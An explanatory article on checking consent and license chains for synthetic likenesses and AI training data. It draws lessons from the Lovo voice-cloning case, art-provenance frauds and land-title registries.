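# Verifying consent and license chains for synthetic likenesses and AI training data

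## What has to be proved before a likeness or dataset item counts as licensed

Generative AI systems learn to produce text, images and sound from large collections of existing material, called training data. Other people own much of that material, and a good deal of it shows or records someone identifiable. The same systems can produce a synthetic likeness, a computer-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice, which many laws call a digital replica. Companies that use training data or synthetic likenesses often hold a record that somebody gave permission. That permission has usually passed through several parties, for instance from an actor to a software company and then to an advertiser. A license chain is the sequence of ownership and permission records from the original rightsholder to a particular use. Verifying it means finding out whether each step happened as recorded, and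 whether the steps together permit what the last user is doing.

An advertising agency makes a radio advertisement for a furniture shop by typing a script into a voice-cloning service. The voice is recognizably that of a working actor who never read the script, and the agency's subscription promised full commercial rights. In another case, a developer downloads a dataset of a million images to train an image model. One image shows a woman at a street market, and the dataset's index gives the photographer's name and the open license under which the photographer posted it. The agency and the developer may both have acted in good faith, but whether the voice and the photograph count as licensed depends on facts that appear in neither the agency's receipt nor the dataset's index.

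### Copyright, publicity and consent

Copyright protects original expression fixed in a lasting form, such as a photograph, a script or a sound recording. It normally belongs first to the person who made the work, or to that person's employer, and gives the owner exclusive rights to copy, adapt and distribute the work. A license is permission from someone who holds a legal right, usually with conditions. In the United States, an owner can grant a nonexclusive license informally, but transferring the copyright itself requires a signed document. Copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), federal judge Oetken held that a new recording that imitates a voice does not infringe copyright in the original recording, because the owner's statutory rights do not cover independent recordings of other sounds and because copyright does not protect a voice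 as such.

The right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, including name, picture and voice, fills some of that gap. In the United States it rests on state law. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of 35 states that recognized the right as of 2020, 25 of them at least partly by statute. New York's statute dates from 1903 and requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Imitation can be enough to violate the right. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ford had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backup singer to sound like her. Protection after death ranges from 20 years in Virginia to potentially forever in Tennessee, so a clone of a dead actor's voice might need the estate's permission in one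 state but not in another.

Consent is a person's agreement to a stated use of their likeness, work or data. One signature sometimes supplies both consent and a license, as when a model signs a release for a photo shoot. In the street-market photograph, the two would have to come from different people. The photographer owns the copyright and can license it to anyone, but cannot consent for the woman, who owns no part of the copyright. A person may also be able to give consent but not the license, as when an actor agrees to be cloned but a studio owns the recordings needed to make the clone.

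A dispute over whether a photographer's license covers the use of his subject's likeness reached a Texas court in 2007. Virgin Mobile's Australian company had used a Flickr photo of a minor, Alison Chang, in an advertising campaign. The photographer had posted it under a ready-made license from the nonprofit Creative Commons. The Digital Media Law Project explains that the license gave copyright permission for commercial use if the company credited the photographer, but neither Chang nor her parents had agreed to the use of her likeness. FindLaw's *When Copyright and Privacy Collide* predicted that Chang would probably win because the photographer could give away his own copyright but not her right of publicity. According to a Creative Commons case summary, the court dismissed the case in January 2009 for lack of jurisdiction over the company, so the prediction was never tested.

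Newer licenses, such as Creative Commons Attribution-NoDerivatives 4.0, explicitly exclude publicity, privacy and similar personality rights from the grant. The licensor gives up any such rights of their own as far as the permitted use requires, but the license does not waive anyone else's rights.

The same gap appeared on a much larger scale in 2019, when NBC News reported that IBM had built a dataset with links to a million Flickr photographs to improve facial recognition. Many or all of the photographs were apparently under Creative Commons licenses. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), many photographers said they had never imagined such a use, and the people in the pictures had not consented. IBM replied that the project was research meant to make recognition more accurate and fair. Creative Commons acknowledged in *Use and Fair Use*, a statement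 from the same week, that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". A developer could comply with every license in such a dataset and still not have consent from anyone pictured in it.

### The six links

For an item to count as licensed, six things have to be true together.

| What must hold | Radio advertisement | Dataset photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the one the record describes | The broadcast audio uses the voice named on the agency's receipt | The downloaded image is the one the photographer posted, and not another picture now at the same link |
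| The grantor held the right or could act for the holder | The cloning service had rights from the actor that it could pass on | The uploader took the picture or had authority from whoever did |
| Every other necessary holder agreed | The owners of the source recordings and the script agreed | The woman agreed, where the use requires it |
| The grant is authentic | The actor really made the agreement, and nobody altered it later | The photographer really chose that license |
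| The grant covers this use and is still in force | The terms include cloning and radio advertising, in this territory and on this date | The terms include copying for training, and commercial use if the model is a product |
| The file or model used only what was granted | The service built the voice from the agreed recordings and no others | The developer trained on the listed images and no others |

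A lawsuit against Lovo, a text-to-speech company, resembles the furniture advertisement and suggests where such a chain breaks. The facts are the plaintiffs' allegations, which Oetken had to take as true when ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss in July 2025. Before the voice actor Linnea Sage sold recordings for $400 through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, she asked what they were for. The buyer, allegedly a Lovo co-founder using a screen name, replied that they were "test scripts for radio ads" and would only be used internally. Another buyer, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, paid the actor Paul Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use the recordings only for research. Lovo then offered clones of both voices under the names Sally Coleman and Kyle Snow, and promised paying subscribers full commercial rights. The actors found out from a podcast whose narration,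 made with a paid Lovo subscription, sounded to them like Lehrman.

A reviewer who checked only whether the Fiverr agreement was authentic would have approved the voice. Neither side disputed that the messages were genuine or that Lovo's agents had sent them, and Oetken saw no problem in the agents' use of screen names. The actors had made the recordings themselves. The problem was what the license covered. Under Fiverr's standard terms, buyers of voice-over work got basic rights for any purpose except commercials and had to buy commercial and broadcast rights separately, which Lovo conceded it had not done. The messages plausibly narrowed the permission further.

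The same fault affected Lovo's subscribers differently. Their own terms were broad enough, but Lovo could not pass on rights it had never acquired. Authority, authenticity and scope therefore need checking at every handover, because a document from the last handover proves little about the first. Open licenses have the same weakness. Creative Commons licenses cover only the rights that the licensor has authority to license, and they carry no warranty of title, so a stranger who uploads somebody else's photograph under an open license grants no rights to it.

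Whether the permission is still in force depends heavily on the type of agreement. According to Rijo, advertising licenses are limited by medium, territory, product category and duration, and any use after the term ends is unlicensed. The furniture advertisement could be licensed when it airs in March but unlicensed when it is rebroadcast in June. Creative Commons licenses are irrevocable, so a photographer can't end one by taking the picture down. But a user who breaks the conditions loses the permission automatically, and regains it automatically only by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

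Actual use is the hardest link to see from outside. Sage alleged that Lovo had played part of an original recording to investors, and both actors alleged that Lovo had also used their recordings to train its general voice generator. An agreement to make one clone would not by itself cover either use. Oetken let the claim over the investor presentation proceed but dismissed the copyright claim over training, with permission to amend, because the actors had not explained how the training worked or what it copied, details that outsiders rarely have.

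### When the law may require no license

Some uses are lawful without permission. In the United States, the main legal basis for them is fair use, a defense to copyright infringement. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, and the party claiming fair use must prove it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

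The rulings so far depend heavily on their facts. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Westlaw's headnotes (short editorial summaries of points of law) to develop its own legal research tool. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross meant to compete directly with the owner of the headnotes and used them for a highly similar purpose. The decision was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges specified that the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost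 immediately.

Lower courts have been more receptive on other facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a district judge found that training a language model on books was fair use. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that this decision and another from the same month, *Kadrey v. Meta*, addressed only the records before them. Mahari and Longpre, in *Discit ergo est*, argue that fair use is more likely to protect training on text scraped from the web than training on datasets written specifically to train AI models. A developer who trains on such a dataset uses it for the purpose its author intended, and takes it from a market in which the author could have sold it.

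The European Union's 2019 copyright directive includes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions may copy lawfully accessible works in order to mine them for scientific research. Anyone may mine lawfully accessible works for other purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable.

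These exceptions concern copyright and closely related rights. If training on the street-market photograph is fair use, the developer no longer needs the photographer's license, but this does not affect the woman's publicity, privacy and data-protection rights. Fair use also would not replace the written consent that New York requires for the voice in the advertisement. A developer who relies on an exception should record it as an exception, because the entry "licensed" would be false even if the use were lawful, and a later user with a different purpose might rely on it.

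### How errors compound

Suppose that each of the six links holds in 95% of records, and that a failure in one link makes failure in another neither more nor less likely. The share of records in which all six hold is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735,

or about 73.5%. More than a quarter of the records fail, although each link taken alone looks fairly reliable. For 95% of records to be sound overall, each link would have to hold about 99.1% of the time. A further handover makes things worse. If authority, authenticity and scope each have to hold once more, there are nine links and the figure drops to about 63%.

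Both assumptions are unrealistic. The links are unlikely to be equally strong, since comparing a file with a stored copy is much easier than learning what went into a closed model. If five links hold 99% of the time and the last only 70%, all six hold in about 67% of records. Making one of the strong links perfect adds less than one percentage point, while raising the weak one to 90% brings the total to about 86%. A checker with limited time should probably spend it on the weakest link, which may well have the least paperwork.

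Independence fails in two ways, with different consequences. The first is that faults tend to occur together within a single record. For example, someone who lies about having taken a photograph is also likely to have attached an invalid license. With each link at 95%, the share of fully sound records could be anywhere from 70%, if no two faults ever fall in the same record, to 95%, if they always do. The 73.5% figure is near the bottom of that range, so it may be too low on this count.

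Across records, shared faults are more worrying than independent ones. One defective agreement with Lehrman would have affected every project that used the Kyle Snow voice. The plaintiffs estimated that there could be hundreds of thousands of these projects, while Lovo called sales negligible. Datasets pass on faults in a similar way. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that provenance information, the recorded history of where data came from and who changed it, often disappears when people bundle hundreds of datasets into one, and later users inherit the omission. In a million-image dataset, an average success rate of 73.5% means about 265,000 bad records. If the faults are independent, properly investigating a random sample of a few hundred photographs gives a reasonable estimate of that number. If most of the photographs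 depend on one collector's claim to have cleared the rights, the investigator may just be reading the same claim hundreds of times, and would do better to ask that collector for the original agreements.

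## How forged provenance passes checks in the art trade

An investigator who obtains the original agreements must still decide whether to believe them. Art buyers have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers, and some of the best-documented art frauds depended more on the paperwork than on the paintings.

### What a provenance file contains

In the art trade, provenance mainly means the history of a work's ownership. According to the International Foundation for Art Research's *Provenance Guide* (2009), an ideal record names every owner and gives the dates of ownership, how the work changed hands each time, and where each owner kept it. Few works have such a record. Small galleries close and their books disappear, private owners lose receipts, and some transfers were never documented. Gaps are therefore common even in honest records. Tate, the British museum group, lists the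 history of one small oil on paper as an ellipsis followed by the name R. B. Beckett, and notes that it has no source or date for Beckett's acquisition.

A buyer checking a painting's provenance starts with the object. Its back may carry exhibition labels, collectors' marks or customs stamps, which should agree with the claimed history. The buyer then looks for the work in old exhibition and auction catalogues, dealers' archives, and the artist's catalogue raisonné, a scholarly list meant to include every genuine work. The International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) tells researchers to give a source for each provenance entry and note any gaps. It also warns that experts seldom accept provenance as the only proof of authenticity, because forgers often invent it.

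### Drewe, Myatt and the contaminated archives

In 1986 John Drewe answered a magazine advertisement in which the painter John Myatt offered "genuine fakes" for £150, according to The Art Newspaper. Drewe then commissioned more than 200 paintings in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists, which Myatt made with ordinary household paint. Houghton, who ran Tate's library and archive, recalled in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (2003) that the paintings "were not even good forgeries". She was interested in how Drewe had made people believe in them anyway.

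He began with single documents. He would ask an archive for a photocopy of something on a suitable dealer's letterhead. He cut out the letterhead, pasted it onto a new sheet, and typed the details of an invented sale on a typewriter of the right age. He could add the archive's stamp by pasting in a copy or ordering a facsimile rubber stamp. A photocopy of the finished sheet looked like a copy of a paper in a national collection.

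That method failed if anyone asked the archive for the original. Drewe's more ambitious forgeries avoided this weakness because he put the forged originals on the shelves himself, which librarians, who watch for theft, were not expecting. He gave the Tate Archive £20,000 for cataloguing. Houghton thought this was presumably to gain special status and to speed up work on the papers he wanted to use. As a registered reader, he got a photograph of a fake Giacometti into an album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. He also replaced genuine exhibition catalogues with forged ones, at least two in Tate's library and at least one in the National Art Library at the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A).

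A buyer who followed the paper trail could now find the painting in what appeared to be a 1950s catalogue in a national library. This was a proper check, but it failed because Drewe had written both the file and the source that confirmed it. Even a Nicholson specialist who doubted one of the pictures decided he must be mistaken when he saw the documents.

Checks in the same archives also helped to expose the fraud. The Independent reported that a London dealer who had paid £18,000 for a Nicholson watercolor went to Tate to look up its history and discovered it was a forgery. Tate's archivist could not find the originals of documents that dealers asked her to confirm, and began to suspect they had never existed. She also distrusted Drewe, but had no concrete evidence connecting him with the forgeries, and nobody acted on her reports. V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) says firmer evidence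 emerged by luck, because the museum owned a second copy of one of the catalogues Drewe had replaced. The genuine catalogue lists one Giacometti and has no illustrations, while Drewe's version lists three and illustrates one of Myatt's forgeries.

A court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison in 1999. That October, The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) estimated that nearly 200 of the forgeries might still be on the market, and by 2016 the V&A put the number recovered at only about 70. The museum has kept the forged catalogues and now describes one as a forgery in its online record. Keeping it is probably better than throwing it away, since anyone with a photocopy can look up its source.

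### The Knoedler Gallery

Glafira Rosales, a Long Island dealer, supplied almost no documents, whereas Drewe had put a lot of work into his. Between 1994 and 2008 the Knoedler Gallery, one of the oldest and most respected in New York, sold 32 paintings that Rosales had brought in as works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other famous Americans. All were forgeries by a painter in Queens. The facts below come mostly from *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015), a federal judge's ruling on claims by two sets of buyers.

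Most of the paintings supposedly came from a collector whom Knoedler's staff called "Mr. X". Rosales said he had bought them directly from the artists in cash, his family had thrown away his letters, and his son now wanted to sell anonymously. The gallery never learned his name. Its staff came to believe that the artist Alfonso Ossorio had advised him, and the gallery listed Ossorio in the provenance of a "Pollock" it sold for $2 million in 2001.

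The buyer of that painting had made the sale conditional on a favorable review by IFAR. In October 2003, IFAR reported that it had found no document linking the picture to Pollock or Ossorio, and that the picture's materials differed from those of a known Pollock in ways IFAR called "disturbing". Knoedler refunded the money. According to Ann Freedman, the gallery's president, Rosales called about a month later and said the adviser had actually been a dealer named David Herbert. Knoedler found no evidence for this either, but used Herbert's name in later sales.

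There were other warnings. In 1994 and 1995 the family of the painter Richard Diebenkorn told Freedman that at least two of Rosales' supposed Diebenkorns looked wrong. In 2005 Knoedler asked Rosales to sign a statement that included the owner's guarantee of the works' authenticity. Rosales refused, and the gallery deleted the guarantee. The prices were odd too. Knoedler paid Rosales $950,000 for a "Rothko" and sold it to Domenico and Eleanore De Sole in 2004 for $8.3 million. It paid the same amount for a "Pollock" that it sold to Pierre Lagrange in 2007 for $15.3 million. Goldman recounts that forensic analysis later found two pigments in Lagrange's picture that were invented after Pollock's death.

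Before the De Soles paid, Freedman wrote that eminent scholars had "viewed" the painting, and she named eleven people. Eleanore De Sole took this to mean they had judged it genuine. Nearly all later testified that they do not authenticate art, and many said Freedman had never asked them to. At least two, E. A. Carmean and Stephen Polcari, had also done research for Knoedler. One scholar said he would be surprised if a respected Swiss foundation had exhibited another Rosales painting while having doubts about it. Each viewing or exhibition thus made the next endorsement easier, although perhaps nobody had fully examined the paintings.

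Some of the experts did believe the paintings were genuine. National Law Review's *Object Lessons* quotes Polcari's 2012 testimony that he had never doubted the De Soles' Rothko. The Art Newspaper (2014) reported that Freedman's lawyers cited these consultations, and the hiring of Carmean for years of research, as proof of diligence.

Gardephe thought a jury could find otherwise, and he refused to dismiss the fraud claims against Freedman and Knoedler, citing the shifting stories, the low prices and the missing documents. He also held that a jury could find the buyers' trust reasonable. They were consumers, they had the gallery's statements in writing, and IFAR's months of work on one painting showed how hard the truth was to discover. He distinguished an earlier case in which a gallery bought a fake Milton Avery without consulting the artist's foundation, which was available to examine it.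 That gallery lost because it was in the business of buying art. An advertising agency or AI company that skips an easy check would probably resemble the gallery in the Avery case more than the De Soles.

Mondaq's *The Knoedler Gallery Litigation* reported that the De Soles' trial paused amid talk of a settlement. The parties settled in February 2016, so no jury decided what Freedman knew. The criminal case against Rosales had already established the forgery. *Art Dealer Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reported that buyers paid more than $80 million for more than 60 fakes sold through two galleries. The art lawyer Spencer (2016) noted in *After the Knoedler Trial* that some of the red flags in the case, such as an anonymous owner, are not unusual in sales of genuine works, which creates a difficulty for honest sellers.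 A collector may simply want privacy, so a checker has to consider how many warnings there are and whether the seller's answers hold up when checked.

### What an Art Loss Register certificate covers

A stolen work is usually genuine, so it calls for a different search. The Art Loss Register (ALR), a London company, runs what Gartstein (2025) calls the most prominent private database of stolen art. According to ALR's *Search* page, a single search costs £85 and the database holds more than 700,000 items. If the search finds no match, ALR may issue a certificate stating that the item is not registered in the database and that the company is not aware of other possible claims.

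An Art Loss Register (ALR) search offers limited assurance about provenance. Under ALR's *Terms & Conditions*, the company does not guarantee any item's provenance, takes no responsibility for thefts missing from the database, and caps most of its liability at £10,000. Clients agree that they cannot rely solely on a search as evidence of due diligence. A seller's remark that a work "went through" ALR may mean even less, because staff normally check lots in auction catalogues only against ALR's own database and issue no confirmation for individual items.

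The Art Loss Register (ALR) sometimes makes mistakes. *The Sidon Bull's Head*, a post on the antiquities trade blog Chasing Aphrodite, describes an ancient marble head that disappeared from storage during Lebanon's civil war. The ALR received details of the theft in 2000 but never entered them in its database, and in 2008 it issued a certificate for the piece.

An accurate certificate can be just as misleading. In February 2008 the National Gallery of Australia paid the New York dealer Subhash Kapoor US$5 million for a medieval Indian bronze of the god Shiva. *Questions and Answers Shiva as Lord of the Dance [Nataraja]* (2014) lists the gallery's checks, which included an ALR certificate, Interpol's database, a police website of temple thefts, an Indian specialist and an independent lawyer. Kapoor supplied a 1970 receipt from a Delhi dealer, a letter from the buyer's wife, and a receipt for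 his purchase from her in 2004. The gallery confirmed that people of those names existed at the addresses given, but for privacy reasons it did not contact the previous owner, and it relied on Kapoor for the couple's biography.

The ownership history was false. According to Chasing Aphrodite, smugglers had sent Kapoor a photograph of the bronze in October 2006, soon after thieves took it from a temple in Tamil Nadu. He obtained the ALR certificate in April 2007. ALR had correctly reported that nobody had registered the bronze as stolen, but nobody could have done so yet, because villagers discovered the theft only in 2008.

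How far a clean search should reassure a buyer depends on how much of the bad material the database contains. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 objects on some market are stolen, and that the database lists a share *c* of those and catches every one it lists. The search clears the 900 sound objects and 100(1 − *c*) stolen ones, so the chance that a cleared object is stolen is

100(1 − *c*) / [900 + 100(1 − *c*)].

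Suppose an object has a 10% risk of being stolen. If the database lists 90% of stolen objects, a clean result reduces that risk to about 1.1%, but if it lists 30%, the risk is still 7.2%. For recently looted antiquities, the share listed must be close to zero, so the buyer learns almost nothing from a clean result. Julian Radcliffe, founder of the Art Loss Register (ALR), told Chasing Aphrodite, "We all know illegal excavations are not in the database." He said the company kept issuing certificates for antiquities because police found the audit trail useful.

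ALR's clients can also have opposing interests. Its terms allow it to take money from both the people who register losses and the people who search. Radcliffe said that over half of its income came from searches and about 40% from recovering stolen works. In a dispute that became public in 2008, the dealer Michael Marks paid for a search on paintings by F. N. Souza. Radcliffe told Marks that there was no problem with title and that Radcliffe had a client who would buy the works from him. The paintings were on the database, and Radcliffe accepted in court that he had misled Marks.

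Payment also affects the depth of a search. *Stolen art?* (Burns, 2015) reported that ALR had certified an El Greco that the Gestapo had seized from a Viennese industrialist. The certificate gave an undated ownership history that ALR had "taken on trust" from the gallery that requested the certificate. The heirs had registered the painting with a New York claims office in 2004, but ALR did not check every item registered there. Its general counsel explained that ALR ran 360,000 searches a year, and that how thoroughly it searched for auction houses depended on what they would pay.

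### What provenance research has caught

Similar research has exposed many false histories, sometimes before a sale. In 2005 the dealer Nancy Wiener offered the Royal Ontario Museum an ancient Indian Buddha, along with a report by the scholar Donald Stadtner authenticating it. According to Chasing Aphrodite, a curator telephoned Stadtner, who said he believed the statue had left India illegally and that its ownership history was invented. The museum declined it. The National Gallery of Australia then bought the statue for $1.08 million. It had Stadtner's report on file but did not call him until 2014.

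The Australian gallery at first responded to reports about the Shiva bronze by saying there was no conclusive evidence of theft, but Australia returned it in 2014. The gallery also commissioned a former High Court judge, Susan Crennan, to review its Asian works. In the first results, reported in Chasing Aphrodite's *The Crennan Report* (2016), 22 of 36 objects had insufficient or questionable documentation. The gallery now judges provenance on the balance of probability, according to Artnet News' *The National Gallery of Australia Returns to India 13 More Works*.

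A curator at the Metropolitan Museum in New York recognized the Lebanese head in 2014 while it was on loan there. Databases help too, and ALR now also records objects at museums and archaeological sites before anyone steals them, which would address the gap that let the Shiva through. Forgery has continued despite these measures, and in April 2026 two people pleaded guilty in a scheme to sell more than 200 counterfeit works, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two Individuals Plead Guilty to Prolific Counterfeit Art Scheme* (2026).

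### Testing a release or a dataset license

Someone checking the cloned voice in the furniture advertisement should confirm the release with a source the seller could not have falsified, most obviously the actor, reached through a union or agent rather than the telephone number on the release. An open question is best. Stadtner's report was authentic, but only a conversation revealed what he thought of the export. Likewise, Linnea Sage could have confirmed that her messages with Lovo's buyer were genuine and then explained that she had agreed only to internal use.

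The dataset's index entry for the street-market photograph may be copied from what the uploader typed on a website, so a match between the two is weak evidence. An older copy of the page, or an earlier publication of the picture, would be better evidence, for the same reason that the V&A's duplicate catalogue was. An official register helps only to the extent that its keepers check what people file.

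If a seller says that lawyers or experts have reviewed a license, the buyer should find out who paid them, what documents they saw and what question they answered. "Reviewed" may mean as little as "viewed" did in Freedman's letter. The Art Loss Register (ALR)'s *Guidelines and requirements for submitting searches of ancient, Asian and ethnographic art* are a useful model for supporting statements. The signatory must have no family or financial tie to the parties, take no reward, give full contact details, describe when and where they saw the object, and accept that ALR may show the statement to others. These rules would suit a studio engineer who witnessed a recording session, but not the actor, who has an interest in the deal and normally takes a fee.

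The record should list gaps as findings, as Tate does when it notes what it does not know about Beckett. If a dataset's file begins with the company that compiled it, the entry for the photographer should read "unknown", not "licensed". IFAR treats a missing owner between 1933 and 1938 as more serious for a painting in Germany or Austria than for one in England. For a cloned voice, the most serious gap is probably at the handover from the actor to the cloning company. The file should also include any refusal to sign, like Rosales' in 2005, and any earlier version of the story. Someone who saw only Knoedler's later invoices would not have known that Herbert had replaced Ossorio in it.

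Authenticity and the right to use an item need separate checks, as in the Lovo case. The Shiva was a genuine medieval bronze, but Kapoor had no title to sell. A clean search of complaints or opt-out lists does not prove that a seller has the right, because people can only object to uses they know about. Paul Lehrman, for example, could not have reported the clone of his voice before he heard it on a podcast.

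## Establishing who owns a right with land registries and copyright records

The National Gallery of Australia could check Kapoor's papers only against other papers, because no government keeps a general record of who owns each work of art. Many governments keep a record of who owns land, and the United States keeps a looser one for copyright. How far a buyer can rely on such a record depends mostly on the legal effect of filing.

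### Recording deeds and registering title

Most American counties use a deeds-recording system. A buyer takes the signed deed to a county office, which copies and indexes it. The clerk checks the deed's form but does not decide whether the seller owned the house, so the next buyer has to work that out. Most counties index deeds by the parties' names. A searcher finds the deed that transferred the house to the seller, then the one that transferred it to the previous owner, and so on back several decades. The searcher then works forward, checking whether anyone in the chain also sold or mortgaged the house to somebody else.

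The Torrens system, named after Sir Robert Torrens of South Australia, makes the registry entry itself the title. A registrar examines each application before changing the entry, and the next buyer can read the current entry without tracing its history. England and Wales have their own version of title registration, with a register that holds more than 27 million titles and covers over 90% of the land, according to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

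### A forged deed in each system

Suppose Ana owns a house worth $400,000. While she is abroad, a forger signs her name on a deed and sells the house to Ben. Ben suspects nothing, pays the full price and files the deed, and the forger disappears.

Suppose Ben forges a deed to Ana's house and files it. In a recording system, Ana still owns the house, because a forged deed transfers nothing and filing it does not make it valid. If Ben has already sold the house to Carla, Carla loses it, because Ben never owned it.

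Torrens systems have given two different answers. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Britain's colonies, considered buyers who deal with a forger using the registered owner's name. *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999) quotes Lord Watson's opinion that these buyers get no valid title themselves but, once registered, can pass one on. Ana could therefore recover the house from Ben but not from Carla. Lawyers call this deferred indefeasibility because the title becomes unassailable only one sale later.

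The Privy Council took a different approach in *Frazer v Walker* (1967). A woman in New Zealand had borrowed £3,000 against the family property by forging her husband's signature on the mortgage, and the lenders sold the property when nobody repaid them. The court held that registration had made the mortgage valid despite the forgery. Australia's High Court unanimously approved the rule in *Breskvar and Another v. Wall and Others*. Under this rule, called immediate indefeasibility, Ben owns the house as soon as he appears on the register, and Ana has to seek compensation.

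England and Wales take a middle course. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* explains that the registrar must normally correct a mistake in the register, including one caused by forgery. But if the registered owner is in possession of the land, the registrar needs their agreement, unless they contributed to the mistake through fraud or carelessness or it would be unjust not to correct it. Whoever loses out can claim compensation without having to show that the registry was at fault.

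| System | Who ends up with the house | Who bears the loss, and who may compensate them |
|---|---|---|
| US deeds recording | Ana, even if Ben has resold it | Ben or Carla, who may have title insurance |
| Torrens, deferred | Ana, or Carla if Ben has resold it | Ben before a resale, Ana after it. Ana can claim on a public fund, but Ben's claim depends on the statute |
| Torrens, immediate | Ben | Ana, from a public fund |
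| England and Wales | Usually Ana if she is still in possession, but Ben may keep it if he has moved in | The other party, from HM Land Registry's indemnity fund |

The public funds place conditions on claims. The South Australian Government's *Assurance Fund* page says claimants should first proceed against the person whose action caused the loss. In New South Wales, the Office of the Registrar General's *Claim for Compensation from the Torrens Assurance Fund* lists reasons for refusing a claim, including that the loss is more than six years old or was caused by a solicitor's fraud or negligence. According to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Torrens Title* (1989), landowners originally paid for that fund through state charges similar to insurance premiums, which were due when land entered the system and when it passed on an owner's death.

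Whether Ana or Ben should keep the house is a hard question because neither did anything wrong. Immediate indefeasibility lets every buyer trust the register, and Ana still gets money. But Ben dealt with the forger and had some chance of noticing the fraud, while Ana had none, and she may care more about the house than about its price. Norsyaza Adani describes a Malaysian case, *Adorna Properties v Boonsom Booyanit* (2001), in which a woman lost her land in Penang to a buyer who had relied on a forged transfer. Malaysia's highest court overruled that decision in 2010.

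Guaranteeing titles has been fairly cheap in England and Wales. HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims in 2025–26, or about nine pence per registered title. Five fraud and forgery claims made up 38% of the amount paid, and the largest payment, £580,183, was for a forged transfer. HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017) puts the 2015–16 bill higher, at £8 million, and says that forged deeds had caused the most loss in recent years.

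### Two buyers and title insurance

Ana herself could also sell the house twice, to Ben on Monday and to Carla on Tuesday. Ordinarily, Carla would get nothing, because nobody can give what they do not have. Recording laws change that result if Ben fails to file his deed. Tushnet (2017) writes in *Benito Arruñada, Institutional* that an owner who has not publicized a claim may lose the property to a good-faith buyer and be able only to seek damages from the wrongdoer.

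The rules vary by state. Under a "race-notice" law, Carla wins if she did not know about Ben's purchase when she bought and she files before he does. Some states protect her even if she files after Ben, as long as she did not know about his purchase when she bought. A few favor whoever files first, regardless of what they knew. None of these rules protects a buyer who relied on a forged deed.

Nobody has to record a deed, but these rules make it risky not to. In *Land Recording and Copyright Reform* (BTLJ, 2013), a summary of her work, the law professor Molly Van Houweling points out that people who want copyright records to be more like land records sometimes miss that land law, like copyright law, does not generally make filing a condition of ownership. Land law instead encourages filing through its rules for who wins when claims conflict. In her view, the best systems protect later buyers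 only if they also file, which gives everyone a reason to add to the record.

American buyers deal with the remaining risk through title insurance. An insurer searches the records, lists the problems it will not cover, and charges a single premium at purchase. If somebody later proves an older claim that the policy covers, the insurer defends the buyer or pays for the loss, up to the policy limit. If Ben had a $400,000 policy and the house was worth $500,000 when Ana reclaimed it, he would be $100,000 short. The policy would not cover Carla, who would need her own. It also does not change the public record, so the next insurer may have to search much of the same history.

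Firstlinks argues that Australia does not need a title insurance market because its titles offices resolve almost all of these risks. That seems slightly too strong, given the grounds on which New South Wales can refuse a claim. But title insurance pays a buyer who arranged it in advance, while an assurance fund can pay an owner like Ana, who had no reason to think she needed insurance.

### How lenders lost track of American mortgages

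A mortgage is also an interest in land, and lenders often sell mortgages to one another. In the 1990s and 2000s they sold so many, mainly to bundle the loans into securities for investors, that filing every transfer with the county came to seem slow and expensive. The industry set up a private company, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), to avoid these filings. Lenders named MERS in the county record as the mortgage holder on behalf of the lender and any later owner of the loan. When one MERS member sold a loan to another, they updated the MERS database and filed nothing with the county.

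This saved fees, and the county record was still technically accurate because MERS was the named holder, but it no longer showed who owned the debt. The MERS database was a poor substitute because it relied on members to report their own sales, and an entry in it did not transfer anything. State courts disagreed about whether MERS could foreclose (force a sale of the house to recover the debt).

When borrowers defaulted in large numbers after 2007, lenders had to prove what they owned. In states where foreclosure goes through a court, they often relied on affidavits, sworn statements by employees who were supposed to have checked the loan files. In 2010, the public learned that some employees had been signing these in bulk without reading them. One at GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month. The five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with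 the federal government and 49 states in 2012. The affidavits mostly repeated what was already in the lenders' computers, so even thousands of them added little independent confirmation.

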